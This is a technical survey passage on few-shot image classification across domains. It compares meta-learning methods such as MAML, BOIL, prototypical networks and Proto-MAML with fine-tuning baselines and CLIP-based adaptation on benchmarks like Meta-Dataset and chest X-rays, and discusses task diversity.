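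Training on more domains could give the model features that are useful in more places. It would not by itself teach the model to change its features, since features good enough for all the training domains can still stay fixed. *BOIL* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) addresses this more directly by reversing ANIL. It freezes the output layer during adaptation and lets only the layers below it adapt, so the model can fit a new task only by changing its features.

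Oh and colleagues meta-trained models on photographs of cars, then tested them on distinguishing five bird species given one example of each. BOIL scored 34.8%, compared with 29.6% for MAML and 28.3% for ANIL. They say that the settings they used suited BOIL, but that BOIL also did best when each method had its own best settings.

BOIL also outperformed MAML within a single domain. When the researchers trained and tested both methods on cars, BOIL scored 56.8% and MAML 45.3%, a wider gap than when they trained on cars and tested on birds. On birds, the car-trained BOIL model still scored far below a BOIL model meta-trained on birds, which reached 61.6% on new species. Changing the adaptation rule therefore recovered only a small part of what the car-trained model was missing.

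Freezing a weight hurts performance only when a new task requires a different value for it. Von Oswald and colleagues found that sparse-MAML outperformed MAML and ANIL when the task distribution changed, even though it froze 75% to 79% of the weights on miniImageNet, mostly in the early layers. It also raised five-example accuracy on miniImageNet from 63.2% to 67.0%. Early layers often detect edges and simple textures, which are likely to be useful in many kinds of photograph.

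### Features that the training classes never needed

Suppose b had always been 0 in the two-coefficient example. The model would not need x₂ and might discard it before the output layer. If it did, changing the whole output layer would not be enough to learn a new task with b = −1, because information about x₂ would no longer reach that layer.

*CrossTransformers* (Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020) describes this problem in image models and calls it supervision collapse. The network keeps the information that separates the training classes and loses other information that a new task may require. This can easily happen in prototypical networks, because training them to place images of the same class close together rewards them for ignoring differences within the class. For example, ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, puts all commercial airliners in one class. Details that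 distinguish one type of airliner from another are therefore no use in training, but a test on types of aircraft depends on them.

To look for the effect, Doersch and colleagues trained a prototypical network on 712 ImageNet classes. For each of a set of images from other classes, they then found the nine images the network rated most similar, searching both the training and test classes. Only 5% of these matches belonged to the same class as the query. Many of the wrong matches for an image came from a single training class, even when they looked quite different from each other. For example, the network matched one picture of a screw to pictures of buckeyes (a kind of tree nut), some single and some in piles. The network seems to have picked up a pattern that meant "buckeye" in training and ignored most of the rest of the picture.

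Such networks score around 50% on new ImageNet classes, while a classifier trained on those classes scores about 84% on the same problems. Supervision collapse doesn't account for all of that difference, because the classifier also saw many more labelled images of the classes it had to recognise.

One remedy changes the training objective so that, in half of the episodes, every support image becomes its own class and the queries are cropped or recoloured copies of those images. The network then has to tell apart, for example, two airliners that share a label. In one set-up this raised accuracy on handwritten characters from 49.9% to 68.5% and on traffic signs from 54.4% to 58.1%. Cropping and recolouring the images without giving each its own class generally made results worse.

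On aircraft, where the explanation seems clearest, accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 58.0%. The method also depended on how the network normalises its internal signals. With the other normalisation option, accuracy on birds fell from 71.7% to 60.9%.

Changing how the network compares images improved accuracy on aircraft more. The CrossTransformer matches parts of a query image with corresponding parts of the support images, such as an engine with an engine, instead of reducing each image to one point. It scored 79.7% on aircraft, compared with 51.6% for a prototypical network trained on the same ImageNet classes. It also keeps a finer grid of image features, which may account for some of the improvement. But its training added no aircraft pictures, so a lack of suitable training data cannot be the only reason the older network failed. Doersch and colleagues found less benefit on textures,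 which have few distinct parts to match.

More episodes built from the same classes would not fix supervision collapse, because they would reward the same features. Dividing the airliners into separate classes by aircraft model would probably improve performance on aircraft, even though it adds no new domain. A new domain should help to the extent that its classes require features the old ones did not, so adding photographs of flowers might do little for aircraft.

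### Narrower features than ordinary pretraining gives

The way a model trains on a set of classes also affects how varied its features are. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2023), in *Understanding transfer learning and gradient-based meta-learning techniques*, compared MAML with two alternatives. One is ordinary pretraining, in which the network learns to classify images from all the training classes together. For a new task, it keeps its features and trains a new output layer. The other is Reptile, which takes several gradient steps on one task and then moves its starting weights part of the way towards the result:

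θ ← θ + ε(θ_T − θ)

where θ_T are the weights after T steps and ε sets how far to move.

Ordinary pretraining lowers the loss at the current weights. MAML lowers only the loss after adaptation, while Reptile's updates depend on the loss at every step of adaptation. In a toy problem with a single weight, the best value was 5 for one task and 100 for the other. Pretraining and Reptile settled in between, where the loss before adaptation was lowest. With 25 adaptation steps per task, MAML tended to start nearer to 100, because the first task's loss was steeper and gradient descent reached 5 faster. The few steps that make MAML's features good enough for the training tasks may not do the same for an unfamiliar task.

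To measure how well the features separated classes, Huisman and colleagues froze them and trained a new output layer on 60% of the images from all the test classes at once, then tested it on the remaining 40%. Features from ordinary pretraining gave the highest accuracy in every comparison, across three network sizes and two datasets, miniImageNet and a collection of bird photographs. MAML's features separated the classes less well as the networks got deeper.

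This is good evidence that MAML learns narrower features, but weaker evidence that narrow features explain its failures on new domains. With the smallest network, MAML had the best few-shot accuracy in every setting, including those that moved between miniImageNet and birds. Across the three methods, the measure of feature breadth correlated only weakly or mildly with few-shot accuracy.

Within each method, the results conflict. For ordinary pretraining, broader features went with better few-shot accuracy in three of four settings. For MAML on miniImageNet, the correlation was −0.77, so runs with narrower features tended to do better. It was −0.85 for models trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds, and +0.90 for the reverse. Huisman and colleagues warn against relying on these figures, because each comes from five runs of only three kinds of network. Researchers also disagree about whether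 pretraining has an advantage when the tasks are very alike. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) argues that it doesn't, and that pretraining and MAML are equivalent in practice in that case.

MAML also specialises to the size of the support sets it is trained on. Huisman and colleagues meta-trained it with different numbers of examples per class and always tested it with one. The more examples it had in training, the worse it did on the test, even though extra examples gave it more information about each training task. With larger support sets, it had less need to learn how to avoid being misled by a single example. Varying the number of examples during meta-training might correct this, but adding more domains would not if every episode still had the same number.

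Huisman and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the objective to address the narrow features, but they did not test one. Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2020) had already tried a similar approach in *Improving Few-Shot Learning through Multi-task Representation Learning Theory*. They measured how evenly the classifiers for different tasks use the directions in feature space by dividing the strength of the most used direction by that of the least used. A ratio of 1 means even use. During training, the ratio rose for MAML and fell for prototypical networks. Adding a term to the objective that keeps the ratio low improved few-shot accuracy.

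Training on tasks that use the features equally does not guarantee that a model can learn tasks outside its training distribution. In the two-coefficient example, suppose a is either 1 or −1 while b is always 1. The two tasks then use both directions equally and the ratio is 1, so training encourages the model to keep x₂. But b never varies, and a model that has stored its value will fail when b = −1.

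## Few-shot image models trained on one domain and tested on others

Two studies from 2019 and 2020 trained few-shot image models on ordinary photographs, then tested them on bird species, diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Meta-trained models mostly did worse than networks that were trained to classify the same photographs without meta-training and then given a new classifier fitted to the support set.

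### From everyday objects to birds

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared four meta-learning methods with two simple baselines in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*. For each baseline, they pretrained a network in the ordinary way, froze its features and trained a new output layer on each support set for 100 steps. One baseline used a linear layer, and the other used cosine similarity, which compares the direction of an image's features with a learned direction for each class.

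The four meta-learners were prototypical networks, MAML, MatchingNet and RelationNet. MatchingNet compares a query with every support image, and RelationNet also learns how to compare them. All the networks started from random weights.

The training photographs came from either miniImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, or CUB, which covers 200 bird species. The table gives the average accuracy of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, over 600 test episodes, each with five new classes and five examples per class.

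| Method | Objects, tested on new objects | Birds, tested on new birds | Objects, tested on birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, linear | 74.3% | 82.9% | 65.6% |
| Baseline, cosine | 75.7% | 83.6% | 62.0% |
| MatchingNet | 68.9% | 84.5% | 53.1% |
| Prototypical network | 73.7% | 86.6% | 62.0% |
| MAML | 65.7% | 83.5% | 51.3% |
| RelationNet | 69.8% | 84.1% | 57.7% |

The linear baseline was the worst method on birds when all the methods were trained on birds, and the best when they were trained on objects. Switching the training data from birds to objects lowered its accuracy on birds by 17 points, compared with 25 for the prototypical network and 32 for MAML. But the baseline also beat all four meta-learners when training used objects and testing used new objects, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on a change of dataset. Chen and colleagues point out that the object classes in miniImageNet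 differ more from one another than bird species do.

Chen and colleagues then let the meta-learners adapt further to each support set. For MatchingNet and the prototypical network, they trained a new output layer on frozen features, as in the baseline. They retrained RelationNet's comparison module and ran MAML for 100 gradient steps instead of a few. MatchingNet and MAML improved a great deal, especially when moving from objects to birds, while RelationNet improved less. The prototypical network sometimes got worse when the training and test classes were similar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the meta-learners had fallen behind because they adapted too little.

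Meta-learners did better than baselines with ordinary training in a test on handwriting. After training on non-Latin characters, the meta-learners scored between 70.4% and 75.6% on digits and English letters with one example per class, while the two baselines scored 63.9% and 64.7%. With five examples per class, the gap nearly disappeared. Chen and colleagues think the baselines had overfitted, because this test did not use the random crops and colour changes applied to the photographs in the other experiments.

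### From photographs to X-rays

CUB's bird images are also ordinary photographs, so the shift from objects to birds is mild. Guo and colleagues also trained on miniImageNet, but tested on four datasets, which they ranked by similarity to ordinary photographs. Crop disease images were the most similar, followed by satellite images, skin lesions and X-rays.

The table gives some of their results with ResNet-10, a ten-layer network. Random guessing would score 20%. In the "random weights" and "frozen features" columns, only a linear classifier was trained on the support set.

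| Target | Examples per class | Random weights | Prototypical network | Frozen features | Fine-tune all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 5 | 69.7% | 79.7% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Crop diseases | 20 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Crop diseases | 50 | 86.6% | 90.8% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| Satellite views | 5 | 58.0% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% |
| Satellite views | 20 | 68.9% | 82.3% | 84.1% | 87.6% |
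| Satellite views | 50 | 71.7% | 80.5% | 86.6% | 90.9% |
| Skin lesions | 5 | 37.9% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 48.1% |
| Skin lesions | 20 | 47.2% | 49.5% | 52.8% | 59.3% |
| Skin lesions | 50 | 50.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% | 66.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 5 | 21.8% | 24.1% | 25.4% | 26.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 20 | 25.7% | 28.2% | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| Chest X-rays | 50 | 26.2% | 29.3% | 36.0% | 35.5% |

Guo and colleagues report that meta-learning trailed simple fine-tuning by 12.8 points on average, but the gap varied a lot between methods. Fine-tuning all layers averaged 67.2% over the twelve settings, 7.5 points above the prototypical network and 17 above MatchingNet. MAML's published average of 38.8% is misleading because MAML ran out of memory in the four settings with 50 examples per class, and the average counts those as zeros. Over the other eight settings, MAML and the prototypical network both averaged 58.1%.

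Transductive fine-tuning, which also uses the unlabelled query images, was the best fine-tuning variant, averaging 68.1%. It scored highest in eight of the twelve settings, including all those for satellite images and skin lesions. Variants that updated only the last one, two or three layers scored highest in the other four. Their averages ranged from 67.2% to 67.4%, so the number of layers updated made little difference, but keeping all the features frozen lowered the average to 64.2%.

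MatchingNet did worse than random weights in eight of the twelve settings. Its accuracy on crop diseases fell from 76.4% with 20 examples to 58.5% with 50, which suggests a problem with how it uses large support sets as well as with its features. Prototypical networks and MAML beat random weights in every setting they completed.

A network with random weights is also a stronger baseline than it sounds, because the linear classifier on top of its untrained features still learns from the support set. With 50 examples per class, this classifier reached 86.6% accuracy on crop diseases. A meta-learner with better features can still do worse if it uses the examples less effectively.

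### A gap between training procedures

The fine-tuned networks and the meta-learners trained on the same miniImageNet photographs, so the fine-tuned networks' lead shows that their way of learning from those photographs prepared them better for unfamiliar images. It doesn't show whether training on more domains helps. The gap also isn't catastrophic forgetting, because these networks had never learned to classify X-rays or satellite views.

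Guo and colleagues suggest that narrow meta-training may explain the meta-learners' poor results, and experiments by Setlur and colleagues support this. Networks trained by ordinary classification beat the meta-learners on unfamiliar classes, but did not beat the best meta-learner on new images of the training classes.

### Adaptation, normalisation and depth

Besides their training, the two procedures differ at test time, when a prototypical network keeps its features fixed but fine-tuning can change them. The 7.5-point gap in the averages from Guo and colleagues can be roughly split into two parts. Frozen features from ordinary training scored 4.5 points higher than the prototypical network, and fine-tuning all layers added the other 3.

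The type of classifier seems to explain little of this. When Guo and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with class averages like those of a prototypical network, the fine-tuning results still averaged 65.9%. Being able to change the features isn't enough on its own either, since Chen and colleagues' baselines used frozen features and still beat MAML, which can change every layer.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* that training and adaptation methods can be chosen completely independently. A fair test of meta-training would therefore use the same adaptation method for every trained network. Chen and colleagues' further adaptation was a step towards this, but still used different methods for different networks.

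Batch normalisation is a less obvious confound. It rescales each internal signal x by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that signal over a set of images:

x' = (x − μ)/σ

A network normally uses averages of μ and σ saved during training. If these come from colour photographs, they may not suit X-rays well. Calculating them from the test images instead adjusts the network to the new domain without labels. According to *TaskNorm* (2020), MAML was designed to do this and seems to reach its published accuracy only when it does, but papers rarely state this assumption. A comparison that gives only MAML this advantage would overstate how well it performs against other methods.

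Transductive fine-tuning, which takes these statistics from the query images, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. On satellite images with five examples per class, it scored 81.8%, compared with 79.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The average gain over all settings was 0.9 points, much less than the gap between fine-tuning and meta-learning.

Network depth can change which method scores highest. With a four-layer network, Chen and colleagues' linear baseline scored 62.5% on new objects, slightly below all four meta-learners. With ResNet-18, the baseline gained almost 12 points and overtook them, while MAML gained only 3. When training and testing both used birds, the deeper network reduced the gap between the best and worst methods from 15 points to 4. The experiment that trained on objects and tested on birds used only ResNet-18, so it doesn't show whether the baseline would also score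 highest with a shallow network.

Earlier studies had also underestimated the baseline because they trained it without random crops and colour changes. Adding these raised the four-layer network's accuracy on new objects from 54.5% to 62.5%.

### Validation tasks and test classes

Researchers usually save several versions of a model during training and keep the one that does best on a set of validation tasks. This works well when the validation tasks resemble the test tasks. In few-shot benchmarks, the two sets of tasks use different classes, and Setlur and colleagues found that researchers can keep a worse version as a result. On one benchmark, the selected versions scored 0.7 to 1.2 points below the best ones, while the best versions of competing methods often differed by less than 1.5 points.

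Choosing a model by its accuracy on new images of the training classes is not reliably better. In one of Setlur and colleagues' experiments, this accuracy rose along with accuracy on the test classes, but in another it kept rising after test-class accuracy had begun to fall.

For the test from objects to birds, Chen and colleagues chose which version of each meta-learner to test by using 50 bird species that were not in the final test. The meta-learners still lost, despite getting some help from the target domain. Guo and colleagues trained for a fixed 400 passes and left the choice of settings for a new domain to later work. Better settings might have helped some of their methods, but a 7.5-point gap is large compared with the selection errors Setlur and colleagues measured.

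A small number of test classes can also reverse a close result. Setlur and colleagues compared two models whose true accuracy differed by 0.5 points over 120 classes. On random sets of 20 of those classes, the worse model came out ahead 15% of the time. Running more episodes doesn't solve this if they all use the same classes. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) lists seven classes for the skin-lesion collection, which allow only 21 different sets of five. Results on this collection may not carry over to other skin conditions.

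The ranking of methods can also change from one kind of unfamiliar task to another. Setlur and colleagues found that MetaOptNet, which meta-trains features for use with a linear classifier, beat prototypical networks by 1.5 points on new classes from miniImageNet. On Guo and colleagues' four targets, MetaOptNet trailed prototypical networks by 2.4 points.

### Distance and difficulty

Accuracy on Guo and colleagues' targets falls as the targets become less like photographs, but some of the targets may simply be harder. In *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured difficulty separately by training networks on labelled images from 20% of each target collection and running few-shot tests on the rest. These networks had already seen the domain and its classes, so their accuracy is a rough upper limit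 for each target.

The table compares these results with those from Guo and colleagues' frozen features. Both come from a ResNet-10 with a linear classifier and five examples per class. The last column shows the share of the possible gain over random guessing that training on photographs achieved.

| Target | Trained on photographs | Trained on target images | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
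| Crop diseases | 87.5% | 99.0% | 85% |
| Satellite views | 75.7% | 95.4% | 74% |
| Skin lesions | 43.6% | 56.9% | 64% |
| Chest X-rays | 25.4% | 36.6% | 32% |

Much of the fall in accuracy comes from the difficulty of the test images. Even a network trained on labelled X-rays got only 36.6% right, and training on photographs instead lowered accuracy by fewer points on X-rays than on satellite views. But the share of the possible gain falls in the expected order, so distance from photographs probably matters too. The exact shares are uncertain because the two studies trained their networks somewhat differently.

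The ranking by distance is open to question. Oh and colleagues measured the distance between the average features of the target classes and those of ordinary photographs. X-rays were the furthest away for most of the networks they used to extract the features, but satellite views were closer than crop diseases. With several networks, crop diseases were also further away than skin lesions, even though crop diseases are much easier to classify.

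### Results with large pretrained models

By 2026, researchers were testing much larger models on the same four targets. A common choice is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. It can classify an image without any examples by comparing it with the names of the possible classes. In *Intervene or Trust CLIP?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also developed an improved version called CoGA.

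The table compares their results with those of Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning, using five examples per class. It also includes two other recent methods from Liu and colleagues' comparison. IM-DCL uses a ResNet-10, and REAP uses DINO, a larger model pretrained on images without labels.

| Method | Crop diseases | Satellite views | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, fine-tune all layers (2020) | 89.3% | 79.1% | 48.1% | 26.0% |
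| ResNet-10 with IM-DCL (2024) | 95.7% | 89.5% | 52.7% | 28.9% |
| DINO with REAP (2025) | 96.7% | 91.8% | 55.3% | 28.3% |
| CLIP with LoRA | 96.2% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| CLIP with LoRA and CoGA (2026) | 97.4% | 93.6% | 58.0% | 26.9% |

The targets still rank in the same order by accuracy. Since 2020, the best score has risen by 14 points on satellite views and 10 on skin lesions, but by only 3 on X-rays, where the small ResNet-10 still does best. A larger version of CLIP and two newer models of the same type did no better on X-rays, scoring about 23% with one example per class. *Random Registers for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2025) found the same order with another CLIP baseline, from 93.1% on crop diseases down to 24.0% on X-rays.

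These comparisons aren't entirely like for like, because CLIP also uses class names, and CoGA adds short descriptions of how the classes look. Using class names also creates a new way for adaptation to fail. Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning*, found that training CLIP to separate the classes better by their images alone made it worse at matching images to class names, which is how it classifies them.

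Forgetting is also possible now, since the models begin with relevant abilities. Before adaptation, CLIP correctly classified 62% of the labelled examples of crop diseases and satellite views in Liu and colleagues' one-example tasks. Its accuracy was 30% on skin lesions and 21% on X-rays, about the same as guessing. In episodes where CLIP already classified at least half of the examples correctly, stronger adaptation lowered accuracy by 1.3 points compared with gentler training that kept part of the original model's prediction. In the other episodes, it raised accuracy by 0.7 points. CoGA therefore tests the original model on the support set to determine how to adapt it.

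A domain that is unfamiliar to CLIP isn't necessarily hard to learn. Before adaptation, CLIP scored 24% on images from inside the digestive tract and 21% on images of the retina. After adaptation with CoGA, it averaged 75.8% on the digestive tract images and 44.3% on the retinal images over tasks with one and five examples. If both kinds of image were about equally unfamiliar, distance from the pretraining data can't explain the gap after adaptation.

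### What pretraining had already covered

OpenAI has not published CLIP's training data, so outsiders can't check directly which of these domains it included. Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, argue that the model had almost certainly seen most of the standard few-shot test collections. They used unlearning to remove CLIP's knowledge of the test classes, then applied 13 few-shot methods to the altered model. Accuracy fell by 55% on average, and for CoOp, a widely used method, it fell from 71.4% to 15.3%.

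This probably overstates how much the methods benefited from earlier exposure. With no examples, the altered model scored 0.035%, far below chance. A model that had never seen the classes should score near chance, so the unlearning seems to have trained this one to avoid the right answers. Kravets and colleagues found similar trends in smaller models trained from scratch without certain classes, which supports the direction of the result, though not necessarily its size.

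CLIP's 62% accuracy on crop diseases and satellite views suggests that its pretraining data included similar images, so high scores on these tasks are weak evidence of out-of-domain performance. Its chance-level accuracy on X-rays is harder to interpret. The pretraining data may have included hardly any X-rays, or it may have included many without CLIP learning to connect them with disease names.

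## Whether adding more image domains to meta-training helps

Meta-training on ordinary photographs prepares a model poorly for satellite images or X-rays, so an obvious remedy is to add more domains. Triantafillou and colleagues tried this with Meta-Dataset, their combination of ten image collections. Accuracy rose sharply on three of the domains they added to the training data. On the other domains, it changed much less and often fell.

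### One training collection or eight

Each model was trained in a narrow and a broad version. The narrow version used 712 classes of ImageNet photographs. The broad version added handwritten characters (Omniglot), quick line drawings, aircraft, birds, textures, fungi and flowers, for a total of eight collections. Two more collections were used only for testing: German traffic signs and MSCOCO, which consists of everyday objects cropped from photographs. None of the test classes appeared in training.

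Each test episode used a single collection and usually had 5 to 50 classes, so guessing would score 2% to 20%. The table shows the average accuracy of prototypical networks over 600 episodes per collection.

| Test collection | In the broad training? | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on eight collections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Yes | 59.98% | 79.56% | +19.58 |
| Aircraft | Yes | 53.10% | 71.14% | +18.04 |
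| Quick Draw | Yes | 48.96% | 64.88% | +15.92 |
| Flowers | Yes | 85.27% | 86.85% | +1.58 |
| Fungi | Yes | 39.71% | 40.26% | +0.55 |
| Textures | Yes | 66.56% | 65.18% | −1.38 |
| Birds | Yes | 68.79% | 67.01% | −1.78 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 50.50% | 44.50% | −6.00 |
| Traffic signs | No | 47.12% | 46.48% | −0.64 |
| MSCOCO | No | 41.00% | 39.87% | −1.13 |

The margin of error on most of these scores is about one point, so many of the smaller changes could be chance. The gains on characters, drawings and aircraft are far too large to be chance, and all seven methods in the study improved on all three. Characters and drawings look very different from ImageNet photographs. Aircraft appear in ImageNet, but it has only one class for airliners, so a model trained on it doesn't learn to tell types apart.

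Adding images of birds, fungi, flowers and textures to meta-training made little difference to performance, even on new classes from those same collections. Training on ImageNet had probably already given the model most of the features these tasks require.

If varied training gave a model features that work everywhere, accuracy should also have risen on the two collections kept for testing. Results on these varied by method:

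| Method | Traffic signs, ImageNet training | Traffic signs, broad training | MSCOCO, ImageNet training | MSCOCO, broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest support image | 44.6% | 40.1% | 30.4% | 29.6% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning | 66.8% | 66.7% | 34.9% | 35.2% |
| MatchingNet | 47.8% | 55.6% | 35.0% | 28.8% |
| Prototypical network | 47.1% | 46.5% | 41.0% | 39.9% |
| MAML | 50.9% | 42.9% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
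| RelationNet | 33.7% | 37.5% | 29.2% | 27.4% |
| Proto-MAML | 48.8% | 52.4% | 43.7% | 41.7% |

On traffic signs, three methods gained between 3.6 and 7.8 points, while MAML lost 8. The average change was +0.3 points. Signs are simple printed symbols, so training on characters and drawings may have helped some methods. On MSCOCO, six of the seven methods got worse, and the average change across all seven was -2.5 points. MSCOCO resembles ImageNet, and the two methods that lost the most on ImageNet, MatchingNet and MAML, also lost the most on MSCOCO.

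Proto-MAML, which Triantafillou and colleagues introduced, gained on traffic signs and had the best average rank in both kinds of training. It uses the fact that a prototypical network is a linear classifier in disguise. The squared distance between an image's features g and a prototype c_k expands to

−‖g − c_k‖² = −‖g‖² + 2c_k·g − ‖c_k‖²

The term ‖g‖² is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The remaining terms form a linear layer with weights 2c_k and bias −‖c_k‖². Proto-MAML starts its output layer at these values, which gives it a sensible classifier at the start of each task. It then adjusts both the layer and the features with gradient steps, as MAML does.

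On traffic signs, how a model learned a new task mattered far more than how many domains it was trained on. Fine-tuning after ordinary training scored almost 20 points higher than a prototypical network, whichever training set was used.

### Confounds in the comparison

Triantafillou and colleagues drew each training episode from one of the collections, each with equal probability, so ImageNet supplied about an eighth of the episodes in the broad training instead of all of them. The 6-point loss on ImageNet may come from less training on ImageNet rather than from conflict between domains.

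Two other choices may have favoured ImageNet. The researchers selected each model's settings by its accuracy on ImageNet validation classes, even for models trained on all eight collections. They also let each meta-learner start from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining usually improved accuracy on ImageNet, birds, fungi, flowers and MSCOCO, but could lower it on characters, drawings and aircraft. Some of the broadly trained models had therefore specialised in photographs before meta-training began.

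*Meta Omnium*, a benchmark released by Bohdal, Tian and colleagues in 2023, provides a fairer way to choose settings. Of its ten collections for image classification, three are for training, three for validation on unfamiliar domains and four for the final test. Researchers choose a model by its combined accuracy on new classes from the training collections and on the validation collections. The benchmark also includes other kinds of problem, such as outlining objects and locating joints on an animal's body, so researchers can use it to test whether practice on one kind of problem helps with another.

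Triantafillou and colleagues also tested whether training in episodes helped. They trained networks without episodes to classify all the training classes at once, then tested them with the methods that prototypical networks, MatchingNet and Proto-MAML use. Episodes usually gave a small advantage when the networks were trained on ImageNet alone. With eight image collections, the advantage often disappeared, and episodes sometimes made results worse. The gains from broad training therefore seem to come mostly from seeing the extra classes rather than from practice at learning varied tasks.

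### Larger networks and separate feature extractors

In *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (2021), Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues tested newer models on most of Meta-Dataset and on 18 tasks from another benchmark, VTAB, with 1,000 labelled examples each. The VTAB tasks included satellite views, eye scans and tissue samples.

One of the models, SUR, has a separate feature extractor for each training domain, a network trained only on that domain. For a new task, SUR computes features with all the extractors and uses the support set to weight them. A task with handwritten characters can then rely mainly on the extractor trained on characters. Bohdal and colleagues note that combining separate extractors has become a common way to do well on many domains, though it requires storing and running several networks.

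Training SUR's extractors on seven image domains helped it on tasks close to those domains, and much less on others. SUR did well on Omniglot and Quick Draw, where its extractors had trained on similar classes. On the VTAB tasks, it did worse than the CrossTransformer, which had trained only on ImageNet. Part of that gap came from SUR's smaller network and smaller images, since upgrading both raised its VTAB accuracy by about 5%. But a small network with ordinary ImageNet training and fine-tuning also beat SUR on VTAB.

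The best model overall was Big Transfer, a large network that trains on ordinary classification and then fine-tunes on each new task. Even when trained only on ImageNet, it beat the other methods by at least 3.5% on Meta-Dataset and 10.4% on VTAB. With JFT, a collection of 300 million images, the leads grew to 7.8% and 14.4%.

More data did not help everywhere. Big Transfer did better on traffic signs when trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images than when trained on JFT or a 13-million-image version of ImageNet. On Omniglot and Quick Draw, the CrossTransformer outperformed the JFT-trained model despite having a smaller network and far less training data. Even a very large dataset can contain little that helps with characters or drawings.

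### Repeating a few tasks

Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, make the strongest experimental case against task diversity. They trained six meta-learning methods and varied how the training tasks were sampled, then tested all of them on the same randomly drawn tasks. Each task had five classes with one labelled example per class. Their samplers included:

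- **Random tasks.** Every task is a new random set of classes. This is the usual method.
- **One task repeated.** The model sees the same five classes throughout training, though with different images.
- **One batch repeated.** The model trains on one fixed batch of tasks, usually 32, over and over.
- **One task per batch.** Every task within a batch is the same, but each new batch brings a new task.
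- **Hard tasks.** Half of each batch consists of the tasks that the model has found hardest so far.
- **Spread-out classes.** A procedure called a determinantal point process favours tasks whose classes have very different features.

The procedure for choosing spread-out classes represents each class as a vector in feature space and picks a set of classes with probability proportional to the squared volume that their vectors span. For two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the squared volume is sin²θ. This is 1 when the vectors are at right angles but only 0.03 when they are 10 degrees apart, so the sampler rarely puts two similar dog breeds in the same task.

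The table shows some of the results. CNAPs uses the support set to generate a small number of task-specific weights. The traffic-sign results come from models trained on Meta-Dataset, whose training data contains no traffic signs.

| Sampler | miniImageNet, prototypical network | miniImageNet, CNAPs | Traffic signs, prototypical network | Traffic signs, Reptile | Traffic signs, CNAPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
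| Random tasks | 48.6% | 64.5% | 39.0% | 48.9% | 52.8% |
| One task repeated | 37.8% | 46.5% | 32.8% | 32.5% | 40.2% |
| One batch repeated | 47.3% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| One task per batch | 47.7% | 64.1% | 38.7% | 48.7% | 35.4% |
| Hard tasks | 47.5% | 59.6% | 38.0% | 45.7% | 47.1% |

Repeating a single task greatly reduced accuracy, but repeating one batch reduced a prototypical network's accuracy by only about a point. On Omniglot, MAML scored 97.2% after training on one repeated batch and 98.4% after training on random tasks. A batch of 32 tasks contains at most 160 of Omniglot's 1,623 characters, so a small share of the characters was nearly enough to match training on random tasks.

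Spreading the classes out didn't help much either. On miniImageNet, the prototypical network scored 47.2% with this method and 48.6% with random tasks. Kumar and colleagues also tested a version that trained on one task at a time for longer. On tieredImageNet, a larger set of photographs, prototypical networks scored 51.1% with a limited pool of tasks and 50.5% with an unlimited one.

They conclude that current meta-learners make poor use of additional tasks. That seems right for the number of tasks within a single collection, but some of their samplers restrict diversity less than you would expect from their names. Using one task per batch still gives the model many different tasks over training. A random batch of 32 five-class tasks would contain about 59 of miniImageNet's 64 training classes, so repeating that batch reduced the number of class combinations much more than the number of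 classes. CNAPs, whose batches of 16 tasks would cover about 47 classes, lost 3.6 points.

Spread-out classes also make the training tasks less like the random test tasks, which sometimes require the model to tell similar classes apart. This mismatch could cancel a gain from greater spread, so the experiment might not show it.

The results on traffic signs conflict with the general conclusion. Repeating one batch cut accuracy by 13 points for CNAPs, 7 for Reptile and 5.5 for MatchingNet. MAML's accuracy didn't fall, but it was only 24.5% with random tasks, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so it couldn't have fallen much further. A repeated batch of 16 tasks contained at most 80 classes, while Meta-Dataset's ImageNet portion alone has 712. Seeing more classes therefore helped some methods in a new domain, especially CNAPs, the most accurate of the six on signs.

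### The diversity coefficient

*The Curse of Low Task Diversity* proposes a number called the diversity coefficient, which directly measures how much tasks differ. Counting domains or classes doesn't show this.

The method passes each task through the same fixed "probe" network, after fitting a new output layer to that task. It then measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight w_i:

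F_i = E[(∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_i)²]

The list of these values, F, acts as a fingerprint of the task, because different tasks depend on different weights. The diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between the fingerprints of two randomly chosen tasks:

diversity = E[1 − cos(F(task 1), F(task 2))]

For example, with a two-weight probe, tasks with fingerprints (4, 1) and (5, 1) rely on the weights in almost the same proportion, so the distance between them is about 0.001. The distance between tasks with fingerprints (4, 1) and (1, 4) is 0.53.

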